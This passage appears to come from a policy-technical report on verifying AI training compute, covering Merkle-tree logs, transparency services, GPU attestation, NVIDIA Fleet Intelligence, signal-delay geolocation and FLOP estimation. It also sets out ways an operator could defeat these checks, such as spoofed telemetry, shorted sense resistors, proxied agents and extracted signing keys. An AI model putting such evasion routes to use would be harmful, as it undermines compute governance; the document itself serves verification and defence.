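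Deciding who should hold the records is harder. An operator that has the only copy can rewrite it. Giving the verifier a full copy makes rewriting pointless, but it also gives the verifier a detailed account of the operator's business. A workable compromise is for the operator to keep the records while outsiders hold short fingerprints of them.

### How tamper-evident logging works

The fingerprint is a *hash*, the output of a function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one digit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

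In a *hash chain*, every entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 500 says that a GPU drew 650 watts, and the operator later changes this to 90. The hash of entry 500 changes, so it no longer matches the copy in entry 501. The operator can correct that copy, but this changes the hash of entry 501, so every later entry has to be changed too. A computer can do this quickly, so the chain is only useful if someone outside already has a recent hash from it. Checking is also slow, because to confirm that an entry halfway through a log of a billion is part of the chain, the verifier has to recalculate 500 million hashes.

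A *Merkle tree* makes the check much shorter. With eight entries, A to H, the operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs (AB, CD, EF and GH), then hashes those in pairs (ABCD and EFGH), and then hashes the last two together to get a single *root*. The root depends on every entry. The operator signs the root, the number of entries and the time together as a *signed tree head* and sends it to the verifier.

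An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the tree. To prove that H is there, the operator provides H and three hashes: G, EF and ABCD. The verifier hashes H and combines the result with G to get GH, then combines GH with EF to get EFGH, and EFGH with ABCD to get a root. If that root matches the signed one, H was in the tree when the operator signed it. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A billion is about 2³⁰, so a proof for a log of a billion entries needs about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

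A *consistency proof* shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose the verifier has the root ABCD from a signed head issued when the tree had four entries. When the tree has grown to eight, the operator supplies the hash EFGH. The verifier combines it with ABCD and should get the root in the new signed head. If the operator has changed entry B in the meantime, the result won't match the new root, and the verifier will have the operator's signatures on both the old root and the new one.

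The operator could still keep two logs and show a different one to each party, which specialists call *equivocation*. To catch this, outside *witnesses*, such as a university and a foreign regulator, can collect the signed heads, check that each is consistent with the last, and compare what they have received. They don't need to see the readings to do this. Two incompatible heads signed by the operator are proof of cheating that anyone can check.

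*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes this approach for an untrusted logger. Auditors check the logger by repeatedly demanding proof that old events are still present and that the log is consistent with its earlier versions. Tests reached more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits a second, according to Crosby and Wallach's slides. A site with 100,000 GPUs would far exceed the first figure if it logged an entry for every GPU every second. But if each of its 12,500 eight-GPU servers hashes a minute of readings into a single entry, the log takes in only 208 entries a second and reaches a billion in about eight weeks. The hashes add less than 1 GB a day.

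The method protects events recorded before the logger became dishonest. If an operator decides to cheat in November, it cannot quietly change its honest October logs, provided that outsiders have the October heads.

### Existing transparency logs

The best-known use of such a log is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that let a browser check it has reached the real website. Nordberg (2014) pointed out in *Auditable logs?* that it uses the Merkle trees Crosby and Wallach describe.

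The IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, has since generalised the idea under the name SCITT. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines an *issuer*, which signs a statement and submits it to a *transparency service*. The service checks the statement against a published policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a *receipt* containing an inclusion proof. Anyone who trusts the service's key can check the receipt offline. The standard is written for software but allows other uses.

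In a compute facility, the operator would be the issuer and an independent body would run the service. The standard lets the operator register only the hash of a record and keep the record itself. The service can refuse entries that lack required fields, such as a chip's serial number. The operator can also register the same statement with several services, so two rival states could each run their own.

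The receipts also help date records. The service logs when it added each statement, so the record must have existed by then, but the operator could have written it at any earlier time. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that the order in the log may differ from the order in which the issuer made the statements. To establish the earliest time a record could have been written, the operator can include the service's latest signed tree head, since nobody could have known that value sooner. The operator could still put old readings in a new record.

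As of late November 2026, the IETF working group's document list, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, shows the architecture as the only finished standard. A standard interface for the services is with the editors, and two receipt formats are still in progress. The list also has dozens of drafts by individuals, including one on completeness in logs that hold only hashes and one on cloud compute. Anyone can submit such a draft, so they have no official standing.

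### What the log cannot show

A log of this kind shows that nobody altered an entry after the service registered it, but not that the entry was true or that the operator entered every event. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can register false statements and can withhold some statements while registering others.

These limits matter more for compute than for software or websites. Crosby and Wallach assumed that the logger was untrusted but that the many separate clients submitting events to it could be trusted. At an AI facility, the operator may control both the log and the software that submits readings, so that software could enter the spoofed values that Gargiulo and Kulp warn of. Software that submits exactly what it receives can still pass on a false reading. *Part-time Power Measurements* describes hobbyists who short-circuit the small resistors a GPU uses to sense its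 current, so that the GPU draws more power than its limit allows. The log would preserve the low reading. Signing by the device would guard against software that falsifies readings, but not against an altered resistor.

Certificate Transparency addresses false entries by letting website owners search the public logs for certificates they never requested. A tenant could similarly check the entries about its own jobs, but nobody outside the operator can check the entries about the operator's own work.

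### Finding missing entries

The operator can make omissions visible by numbering each server's log entries. If the numbers skip from 4,116 to 4,118, entry 4,117 is missing. Numbering doesn't reveal events that the operator left out before numbering the entries. It also doesn't reveal a server that never joined the logging system, which an auditor can find only from the inventory.

*Heartbeats* are log entries that each server makes every minute, even when it has nothing to do, so the verifier can tell a server that has stopped logging from one that is idle. At the site with 12,500 servers, the verifier expects 18 million entries a day and can count them without reading any.

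The parties then need to agree in advance on how to treat gaps. A strict rule would count every missing chip-hour as possible training unless other evidence accounts for it. In the earlier example of a site with 20,000 H100s, unaccounted hours and measurement error already came to 2.0 million of the 2.8 million chip-hours that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs at 16-bit precision. If readings were also missing for 2 per cent of the declared hours, about 780,000, the total would almost exactly match what the run needs, and the verifier could no longer rule it out with any confidence. A gap of 1 per cent would leave a reasonable margin. A rule for late entries is also useful. For example, the verifier might give no credit for a record registered more than a day after the work, unless the operator had reported an outage at the time.

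Honest outages are common at this scale, and they usually leave traces in several records at once.

| Cause | What the records look like |
|---|---|
| An engineer pauses DCGM to diagnose a fault | The detailed counters go blank on every GPU in the server together; NVML readings and heartbeats continue; the audit log has an entry for the pause |
| A server crashes | All its readings stop at once; the scheduler records a failed job; the count of seconds restarts from zero; the last unsaved readings, perhaps a minute's worth, are gone |
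| The monitoring network fails | Many servers fall silent together, then send their stored entries with unbroken numbering and late registration times |
| A GPU goes for repair | One serial number disappears from the readings and appears on a repair ticket |

Deliberate gaps are harder to pass off as accidents if they hide a large run. A large run needs many chips at the same time, usually for weeks, so the gaps would affect a connected group of servers and last about as long as the run, whereas random crashes are scattered and brief. If 500 neighbouring servers lose their detailed counters for three weeks while their energy totals keep rising at the full rate, an engineer forgetting to restart data collection is unlikely to be the reason, and the verifier should ask for those servers' job logs, network records and outside power readings.

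## Proving which chips and software produced the records

A tamper-evident log preserves false readings too, so a verifier needs to know that a real chip produced each reading and that the software between the chip and the log passed it on unchanged. The chip's identity is easier to prove. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can do this by *remote attestation*, in which the chip answers an outside challenge with a signed report. The report also covers the chip's firmware, but not its power draw, counters or workload.

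### One attestation, step by step

The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* gives the parties standard names. An "Attester" produces "Evidence" about itself. A "Verifier" checks the Evidence against a policy and issues "Attestation Results", which a "Relying Party" uses to decide whether to trust the Attester. The Verifier is normally a program that a chipmaker or cloud company runs. A regulator or auditor would be the Relying Party, not the Verifier, so calling the program a *checking service* is less confusing.

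Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware. The GPU contains a private key that its owner cannot normally extract, and NVIDIA has issued a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that a signature was made with the private key. A developer's post on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, lists the steps that follow, and most of the detail comes from NVIDIA's documents.

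The exchange starts with a *nonce*, a random number that nobody has used before. The GPU has to include the nonce in its report. Otherwise the operator could save a good report in January, change the firmware, and present the old report in March. Intel, which runs its own checking service, gives the nonce's length for NVIDIA GPUs as 32 bytes.

The report's contents come from measurements that the device made as it started, when each piece of code hashed the next before running it. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes this process on BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor. One of the card's certificates contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first firmware that can be changed. Another contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. Altered firmware produces a different hash, which it cannot change because earlier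 code has already recorded it.

On a GPU, the request goes through the *driver*, the software the server uses to control the chip. The driver passes the nonce to a processor inside the GPU, which signs the nonce and the measurements together. The driver then returns the signed report. It could block the report, but changing the contents would invalidate the signature.

The checking service confirms that the GPU's certificate traces back to NVIDIA's own certificate, that NVIDIA has not withdrawn the GPU's certificate, and that the signature is valid. It then compares the measurements with *reference values*, the hashes that approved firmware should produce. NVIDIA generates these values when it builds a driver or a VBIOS (the firmware that starts the GPU) and keeps them in its own repository, according to the repository's *Introduction*.

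The verdict is a short list of results. In NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, these include whether the nonce matched, which driver and VBIOS versions the GPU reported, and whether the measurements matched. NVIDIA's service signs its verdicts, according to its *Introduction*, so an operator can forward one to the auditor but cannot edit it. A match shows that NVIDIA published the firmware, but the firmware could be an old version with a known security flaw, so the auditor should also set a minimum version.

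### What a pass proves

A pass shows that the response to the challenge was signed with a genuine NVIDIA key and that the key's chip had started with known firmware. If an operator returns 20,000 valid reports signed with 20,000 different keys, it has access to at least 20,000 genuine chips, but the reports can't show whether it has more. They also can't show where the chips are, because the operator can forward a challenge over the internet to a chip anywhere.

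A pass also does not show which job the chip ran or for how long. NVIDIA's firmware is the same for training and inference, and the GPU does not measure the customer's program, so a chip that had trained a model for a month would give the same results as one that had sat idle.

The report also describes the chip at only one moment. If a check comes once a day at a predictable time, the operator could in principle load flawed firmware afterwards and restore the approved version before the next check. Challenges at random times make this risky. If a chip runs unapproved firmware 10 per cent of the time, thirty random challenges have about a 96 per cent chance of catching it (1 − 0.9³⁰). This works only if the deadline for answering is shorter than the time needed to restart the chip with the approved firmware.

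The most important limit for compute rules is that genuine firmware doesn't guarantee accurate counters. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, as sending readings from the GPU to the driver, then to NVML and DCGM, and then to a program called the *agent*, which can export them. Everything after the GPU runs on the operator's server, so an operator with administrator rights could replace one of those programs, and the GPU would probably still pass attestation. The GPU's report includes "driver" measurements, but it is unclear what they cover, which is the subject of the developer's forum post, and a GPU has no obvious way to inspect code on the server's main processor.

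### Extending the proof to telemetry

The most direct solution is for the chip to sign its own readings. A processor inside the GPU would read the counters over a path that the driver cannot alter, and sign them before they leave the chip. The operator could then delay or delete a reading but not change it.

Signing alone does not prevent the replay that Gargiulo and Kulp warn of, since yesterday's readings also have valid signatures. Each record therefore needs the chip's identity, a sequence number and a recent nonce from the verifier. Such records would need little storage. If each takes 200 bytes and every GPU sends one a minute, a site with 100,000 GPUs produces about 29 GB a day, less than a tenth of the space needed to store nine unsigned readings per GPU every second.

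Running totals would be especially useful. If a GPU kept a count of its matrix-multiplication cycles that nobody could reset, a verifier could use two signed readings, taken at the start and end of a quarter, to calculate an upper limit on the GPU's arithmetic over that period. GPUs already keep an energy total, but NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* defines it as the energy used since the driver was last reloaded, so an operator can reset it.

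Some records will always need software outside the chip, for example to match a reading with a job. Attestation can cover that software too. Modern server processors can run a program in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area whose contents even an administrator cannot normally read or change, and can report the program's hash. NVIDIA's documentation describes a broker called Trustee that checks such evidence before it releases secrets to a program. If the secret were the key for signing telemetry, only the approved monitoring program would receive it, and a valid signature would show that this program had sent the reading.

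Intel explains that a GPU in this protected mode relies on the environment on the main processor to establish trust in the GPU and manage its data. The monitoring program would probably have to share that environment with the job it was monitoring, so someone would have to make sure that the job could not interfere with the program.

| Mechanism | What it would prevent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GPU signs its identity and firmware measurements | Passing off a fake or altered chip as genuine | On sale |
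| Switches and network cards sign theirs | Running altered firmware on the network | On sale for several NVIDIA products |
| Monitoring program runs in a protected environment | Replacing the program with a dishonest one | The parts are on sale; Fleet Intelligence runs its agent as an ordinary program |
| GPU signs its own counters, with a nonce and sequence number | Forging or replaying readings | Proposed |
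| Separate secure processor monitors the accelerator inside a tamper-resistant case | Forging readings; in some designs, exceeding a compute limit | Proposed |

Researchers call the proposed designs *hardware-enabled mechanisms*. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara et al., 2025) discusses chips that could report how much compute a training run used and the layout and location of its cluster, but treats much of the engineering as an open question. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) proposes the separate processor and protective case. Until something like this exists, a verifier who receives telemetry from an operator's server still has to trust the operator, even if every GPU in the building passes attestation.

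### NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing in commercial use to outside monitoring of AI chips. Before its release, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described it as optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in. NVIDIA presented it as an opt-in service for finding faults and making better use of GPUs. The owner installs a software agent on each server, and the agent sends data to a portal hosted by NVIDIA. The agent can read the server's settings but not change them. NVIDIA has published the agent's code, so customers can check what it collects.

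NVIDIA's list of the data its agent collects includes each GPU's serial number, driver and VBIOS versions, and the server's public internet address and last start time. The recurring readings include power, clock speed, memory use, traffic between GPUs and the activity of the matrix-multiplication circuits. By default, the agent sends its readings every minute, and NVIDIA keeps the data for 365 days. Although the service is sold for maintenance and inventory, it already gathers the minimum set of readings needed for a claim about total compute and keeps them long enough to cover most training runs.

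The firmware check follows the steps described above. NVIDIA runs it daily or when the customer asks, and shows a pass or fail for each GPU. It works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. According to NVIDIA's *DEB Installation*, Fleet Intelligence runs on the older Hopper generation without attestation. The 20,000 H100s in the earlier example are Hopper chips, so an auditor of that site would get unsigned serial numbers from ordinary software. Hopper GPUs can produce attestation reports in NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, but the Fleet Intelligence check applies only to machines outside that mode.

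The operator also controls the agent. The settings in NVIDIA's *Configuration* let an administrator stop sending metrics, turn off attestation or lengthen the interval between checks. NVIDIA's sample settings turn off the component for DCGM's profiling counters, which include tensor activity. NVIDIA's *Usage* gives a single command that removes a server from the service. These options are sensible in a maintenance tool, because the customer has no reason to deceive itself.

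A verifier would notice some of this. A server that stops reporting leaves a gap in the portal, and NVIDIA could compare the enrolled serial numbers with its sales records to find chips that never joined. But by default the agent retries a failed transmission only three times, and each transmission covers only the last minute, so an hour-long network fault would probably leave a similar gap in NVIDIA's copy. The server keeps its own copy for 24 hours by default, so an auditor would have to request it within that time.

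False readings would be harder to notice than missing ones. The agent identifies itself to NVIDIA with a token stored on the server. An administrator could in principle use that token to send invented readings while the real GPU continued to pass its daily check. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes how customers can download their inventory as a CSV file, which anyone can edit, so an auditor would do better to get the inventory directly from NVIDIA.

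### From an optional tool to export-control audits

In 2026, NVIDIA began requiring some customers to enrol in the service. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners, which gives them preferred access to its chips. Elsewhere, enrolment remained voluntary, and NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

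On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for *neoclouds* outside the United States. Neoclouds are companies that mainly rent out GPUs. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* quotes NVIDIA's description of the service as a way for customers to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is the US agency that enforces export controls. NVIDIA also said it would continue to check products at customers' sites after delivery.

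Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. This is NVIDIA's own figure, and it counts GPUs already in the service, not those subject to the new requirement. It is also small compared with the capacity of the Colossus 2 site alone.

The announcement left out much of what an auditor would need to know. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no start date or list of covered chips and did not say whether BIS would receive data outside audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that NVIDIA has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties.

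Fleet Intelligence cannot attest GPUs older than Blackwell. Tom's Hardware describes an investigation by the nonprofit C4ADS that traced $13.4 million worth of these older GPUs (A100, H100 and AD102-series) through regional trade routes. An audit of such chips would depend on delivery records and site visits, with the software's inventory as a cross-check.

The audits also concern where chips are rather than what they compute. NVIDIA has not said that anyone will use the data to estimate training compute. A regulator who wanted to make such an estimate would have roughly the right kind of readings but no proof that the operator had not altered them.

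### Locating a chip by signal delay

Fleet Intelligence records location in a "compute zone" field, but the operator fills it in. The server's internet address is only slightly better evidence of location, because the agent can send its data through a *proxy*, an intermediate computer with its own address. Companies use proxies for ordinary security reasons, so using one is not suspicious.

Signal delay is stronger evidence because it depends on physics. A server at a known location sends the chip a nonce and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

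greatest possible distance ≈ 100 km × (reply time − processing time), with times in milliseconds.

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply in 5 milliseconds, and the chip needs at least 2 milliseconds to sign it. The chip is then within about 300 kilometres of the server. It cannot be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, because the round trip through fibre would take at least 45 milliseconds. A cautious verifier would allow 150 kilometres per millisecond of round-trip time, since radio signals travel faster than light in fibre.

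The reply must carry the GPU's signature, so a proxy in Singapore could not answer for a GPU in another country, as it could with an ordinary network ping. The proxy would have to forward the nonce to the GPU and wait for the signed reply, which would add a detectable delay.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, because an operator can add delay but cannot remove it. Network congestion can make a nearby chip look distant, so a slow reply proves very little. The verifier therefore needs timing servers close to the permitted sites, and has to repeat the test and use the fastest reply. If the time to sign varies by 10 milliseconds from chip to chip, the verifier can't locate a chip more precisely than to within about 1,000 kilometres.

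NVIDIA's version combines attestation data with the time a GPU takes to communicate with NVIDIA's servers, and NVIDIA planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. Reports before its release said it would estimate which country a chip was in. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says the general method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News, relaying Tech Times. A signal in fibre travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so this accuracy probably requires a nearby timing server and a chip with a very predictable response time.

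That accuracy would usually be good enough for export controls, which are mostly about countries. It would fail near some borders, such as the narrow strait between Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru. It is also too coarse to show that certain chips were at a certain site, since another data centre across town would fit the same measurement. And signal delay cannot reveal whether a customer in a prohibited country is using a chip in a permitted one.

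### Physical possession and root keys

Researchers have published physical attacks on trusted hardware, and an operator that keeps the machines on its premises has years to try them unobserved. A signing key stolen this way would be particularly damaging to location checks, because a computer in Singapore could sign for a GPU somewhere else. It would be just as damaging to signed counters, because the thief could sign any number.

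Extracting keys from chips is less useful if every chip has its own key, because the operator would have to repeat the attack on each one. A few stolen keys might hide a few smuggled GPUs, but hiding a large training run could require thousands. Seals, cameras and surprise inspections would make extraction on that scale harder. A verifier should therefore treat attestation from an operator's own machines as good evidence when the concern is casual cheating, but as weaker evidence when the concern is a government willing to spend heavily on defeating it.

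Attestation also requires trust in whoever holds the *root key*, the key at the top of the chain of certificates. NVIDIA holds the root key for its GPUs, publishes the reference values and runs the main checking service. Using that service can also reveal information. Under NVIDIA's terms for the research version of its attestation software, the company collects the customer's internet address and data that identify the GPU.

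Other companies can do some of the checking, but they still depend on NVIDIA. Intel's service sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and copies NVIDIA's result into its own. Intel and NVIDIA also offer ways to run the check locally, and the IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* describes a public interface for downloading the reference values. A local check keeps the customer's data away from NVIDIA's checking service, but it still relies on NVIDIA's certificates and on NVIDIA's claim that a given hash belongs to trustworthy firmware.

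In an agreement between the United States and China, relying on a root key held by NVIDIA would cause different problems depending on which side was being inspected. If China were inspecting an American data centre, it would have to consider whether the US government could compel NVIDIA to certify keys that belonged to no real chip, or to publish reference values for special firmware that under-reported training. Either would allow false records to carry valid signatures. If the United States were inspecting a Chinese data centre, the Chinese operator would worry that NVIDIA could withdraw certificates for chips that reported accurately, or use the monitoring system to learn about the operator's work. A US verifier would have similar objections to a root key held by a Chinese chipmaker.

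Chinese officials have warned NVIDIA against putting tracking features in its chips and raised the possibility of backdoors, Vietnam Star reported. In August 2025, NVIDIA said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). A rival state could not easily confirm such a denial, because it would have to examine both the design and the finished chips.

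Some of these problems have partial solutions. NVIDIA could enter every set of reference values in transparency logs that both states run, so that it could not secretly show either one a special version. Inspectors from both sides could examine the firmware's source code and confirm that it produces the published hash. Each state could also add its own certificate to a chip after joint inspection at the factory, and accept only chips with both states' certificates. None of this would prove that the circuits matched the design, so a state with a lot at stake would probably also want measurements from its own sensors.

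## Calculating the compute and utilisation of a training run

Even perfectly reliable telemetry describes one chip at a time, but a compute threshold applies to a model that thousands of chips trained together. The verifier has to find out which chips took part, calculate how much arithmetic they did, and add any other work that counts towards the same model under the rule. Identifying the chips comes first because mistakes at that step can cause the largest errors. If a run used 16,000 chips and the verifier finds only half of them, the total will be far too low, however precise the counters are.

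### Finding the chips that worked together

The scheduler's log is the natural place to start. On a cluster that one developer operates for its own use, a single entry may correspond to a single training run. A cloud provider's log may show only that a customer reserved 4,000 GPUs for three months. The customer's own scheduler assigns work to those GPUs, which could be one large run or forty experiments in parallel.

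Restarts cause the opposite problem, making one run appear as many jobs. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites Meta's figure of 419 failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from 2024, on 16,384 H100s. That is about one failure every three hours. If every failure led to a new job, the log would contain more than 400 entries for the same run. Those 54 days also account for at most 21.2 million GPU-hours, while Meta reports 30.84 million for the whole model. An auditor who found only the jobs from those 54 days would miss nearly a third of the GPU-hours.

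Storage logs can help show which jobs belong to the same training run. To resume after a crash, a job loads the latest *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the weights and the other data needed to continue training. If job 212 reads a checkpoint that job 211 wrote, then writes a newer file of the same size, the two jobs are very probably part of one run. An evaluation job also reads the checkpoint but doesn't write a new one. File size can help identify checkpoints that someone has renamed, since the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters take up 810 GB at two bytes per parameter.

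The network's *topology*, meaning which chips are connected to which and at what speed, narrows down how a developer could have divided the training of a large model among them. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes several methods. In *data parallelism*, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, works on different examples, and then combines its *gradients* (the calculated changes to the weights) with those of the other groups. In *tensor parallelism*, several chips share the arithmetic of a single layer and exchange results in every pass, so they need the fastest links. A developer can also put successive layers on different chips, each of which passes its output to the next.

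Chips that share a layer will therefore normally sit in the same server or rack, while copies of the model can be at opposite ends of the building. A wiring map shows which chips could have worked together efficiently, but not whether they did, because 20,000 GPUs on one fast network might be running one job or two hundred.

Traffic counters give more direct evidence of which servers worked together. The verifier can link any two servers that exchanged more than a set amount of data, treat each connected group as a possible run, and then check the timing of the traffic. Ordinary data-parallel training exchanges gradients after every step, so all the servers in a run have bursts of traffic at the same interval. If 500 servers have a burst every 11 seconds and another 300 have one every 14 seconds, there are probably two runs.

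The size of the bursts is also evidence of the model's size. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a full set of 16-bit gradients is 140 GB. When *n* copies of a model combine their gradients in the usual way, each copy sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times that amount, which is about 276 GB per step for 64 copies. If the declaration describes a model with only 7 billion parameters, the verifier should ask why the traffic is so heavy.

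Crashes are also good evidence that servers were training together. Servers in the same training job wait for each other at every step, so when one crashes, the rest stop. If 2,048 servers stop within a few seconds of each other at 03:12 and resume together at 03:31, they were probably either running a single job or affected by a fault in something they all share, such as storage. A shared fault should appear in the operator's other records.

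These methods work less well on shared clusters, where they can group together two unrelated jobs that load data from the same storage server over the same network. This would inflate the total. Inference on large models also runs across many chips, which then exchange data much as they would in training. Reinforcement learning can cause an undercount, because the chips that generate attempts may receive new weights only occasionally. Their traffic with the training chips then looks weak, although both belong to the same campaign.

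A verifier who can't tell exactly which chips belonged to a training run can calculate two compute totals, one for the smallest group of chips consistent with the records and one for the largest. Suppose 9,000 chips certainly belonged to the run and another 1,500 might have. If both totals are on the same side of the threshold, the verifier can leave the 1,500 unresolved. Otherwise, checkpoints and job logs for those chips are the obvious records to request next.

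### Two ways to calculate the total

In an annex on training compute, the European Commission (2025) gives two methods and lets the developer choose. The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the average utilisation. If the number of chips changed during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. In one of the annex's examples, 370,000 H100 GPU-hours at a peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent come to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

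The architecture-based method ignores the chips and counts the arithmetic that the model's design requires. For a *dense* language model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute is approximately 6PD, where P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that the model trains on. For each token, the forward pass uses roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass uses about four more, which brings the total to six. A model in the annex with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens therefore needed about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

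Both calculations are worth doing because they rely on different evidence. The number of chips and hours comes from facility records, while the developer supplies the parameter and token counts. A verifier can check the parameter count from the size of a checkpoint, but the token count is harder to check. Storage logs help a little, since reading 12 trillion tokens at four bytes each means reading 48 TB, but a program can keep data on the server and reuse it several times without reading it from storage again.

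Dividing the architecture-based total by the chips' peak output gives an implied utilisation. If this were 80 per cent, about twice what Meta reports for Llama, the most likely explanations would be that some of the chips are missing from the records or that the token count is too high. A figure of 10 per cent might mean that the grouping includes chips from other jobs, or that the developer trained on more tokens than it declared.

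### Which utilisation belongs in the formula

The Commission's annex describes U, the utilisation term in its compute formula, as "the average percentage of GPU utilisation", but the formula needs model FLOP utilisation (MFU). NVML's GPU utilisation counter has a similar name to the annex's term, but it does not measure how much arithmetic the chip does and can stay near 100 per cent for weeks in a healthy training job.

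Dashboards also report figures that could be mistaken for the utilisation value in the formula. The Kempner Institute's tool combines four DCGM counters into a score it calls "Real Utilization". By default, SM activity and tensor activity are each weighted at 35 per cent, memory traffic at 20 and general engine activity at 10. For a GPU with 90 per cent SM activity, 40 per cent tensor activity, 50 per cent memory traffic and an engine that is always active, NVML would show a utilisation of about 100 per cent and the dashboard would show 65.5. The correct value for the formula would be close to 40 per cent or lower. The score is reasonable for an engineer looking for wasted capacity, but a developer who used it in the formula would overstate the compute by more than half.

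Tensor activity is the closest of the common counters, but it still needs three corrections.

The auditor needs to know the number format used in the run, because an H100 runs about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit. The same 40 per cent tensor activity therefore represents about twice as many operations at 8-bit, and an auditor who assumes 16-bit arithmetic for an 8-bit run will get about half the true total. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so a developer can't count an 8-bit operation as less than a 16-bit one. Many runs mix formats, and the auditor then needs the training program's settings or a kernel trace to work out the proportions.

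NVIDIA's chips can skip half the multiplications in a layer if its zeros follow a fixed pattern, a feature called *sparsity*, and data sheets often give the doubled speed that results. Ordinary training doesn't use this feature, so H should be the lower "dense" speed, which for the H100 is the 989 × 10¹² in the Commission's example.

For *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of their many parts, P should be the number of parameters that each token uses. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Its compute is about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 600 billion parameters in the formula would give 5.4 × 10²⁵, which is fifteen times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

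A chip normally stores intermediate results from the forward pass for the backward pass to use. *Recomputation* saves memory by discarding these results and calculating them again later. Recalculating all of them adds an extra forward pass, which raises the number of operations per parameter per token from six to eight. The Commission excludes these extra operations, but the chip's counters include them, so an estimate from counters could be a third too high. That is more than the 30 per cent error that the Commission permits. An auditor can tell whether a job used recomputation from its settings, or from a trace that shows forward-pass kernels running again during the backward pass.

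The 6PD formula has a gap of its own, which is *attention*, the part of a language model that compares each token with the others in the same passage. Its cost grows with the length of the passage. In an efficient program, which skips comparisons with later tokens, attention adds to the rest of the arithmetic a share of about

passage length ÷ (12 × width),

where the width is the number of values the model uses to represent one token. For a model with a width of 16,384, attention adds about 4 per cent when passages are 8,192 tokens long, but 67 per cent at 131,072 tokens. A program that makes every comparison does twice as much of this arithmetic. Developers usually train on long passages only for a small part of the run, so the effect on the total tends to be modest.

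The Commission's footnote on this point appears to contain a mistake. It states that attention is negligible if the model's number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the passage length, but the comparison should be with the model's width. Almost every language model meets the condition as written, since a twelfth of even a million-token passage is only about 83,000.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta has published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to try both methods on a real run. It reports 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion training tokens, 30.84 million H100-hours, and an MFU of 38 to 43 per cent depending on the set-up.

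The parameter and token counts give 6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's own total. At peak speed, the chips could have done 30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² = 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the reported chip-hours. The implied utilisation is about 35 per cent, below Meta's reported range.

| Utilisation in the formula | Source of the figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | Implied by the token count | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
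| 38% | Low end of Meta's reported MFU | 4.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 43% | High end of Meta's reported MFU | 4.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | The Commission's assumption in its examples | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 100% | GPU utilisation mistaken for MFU | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

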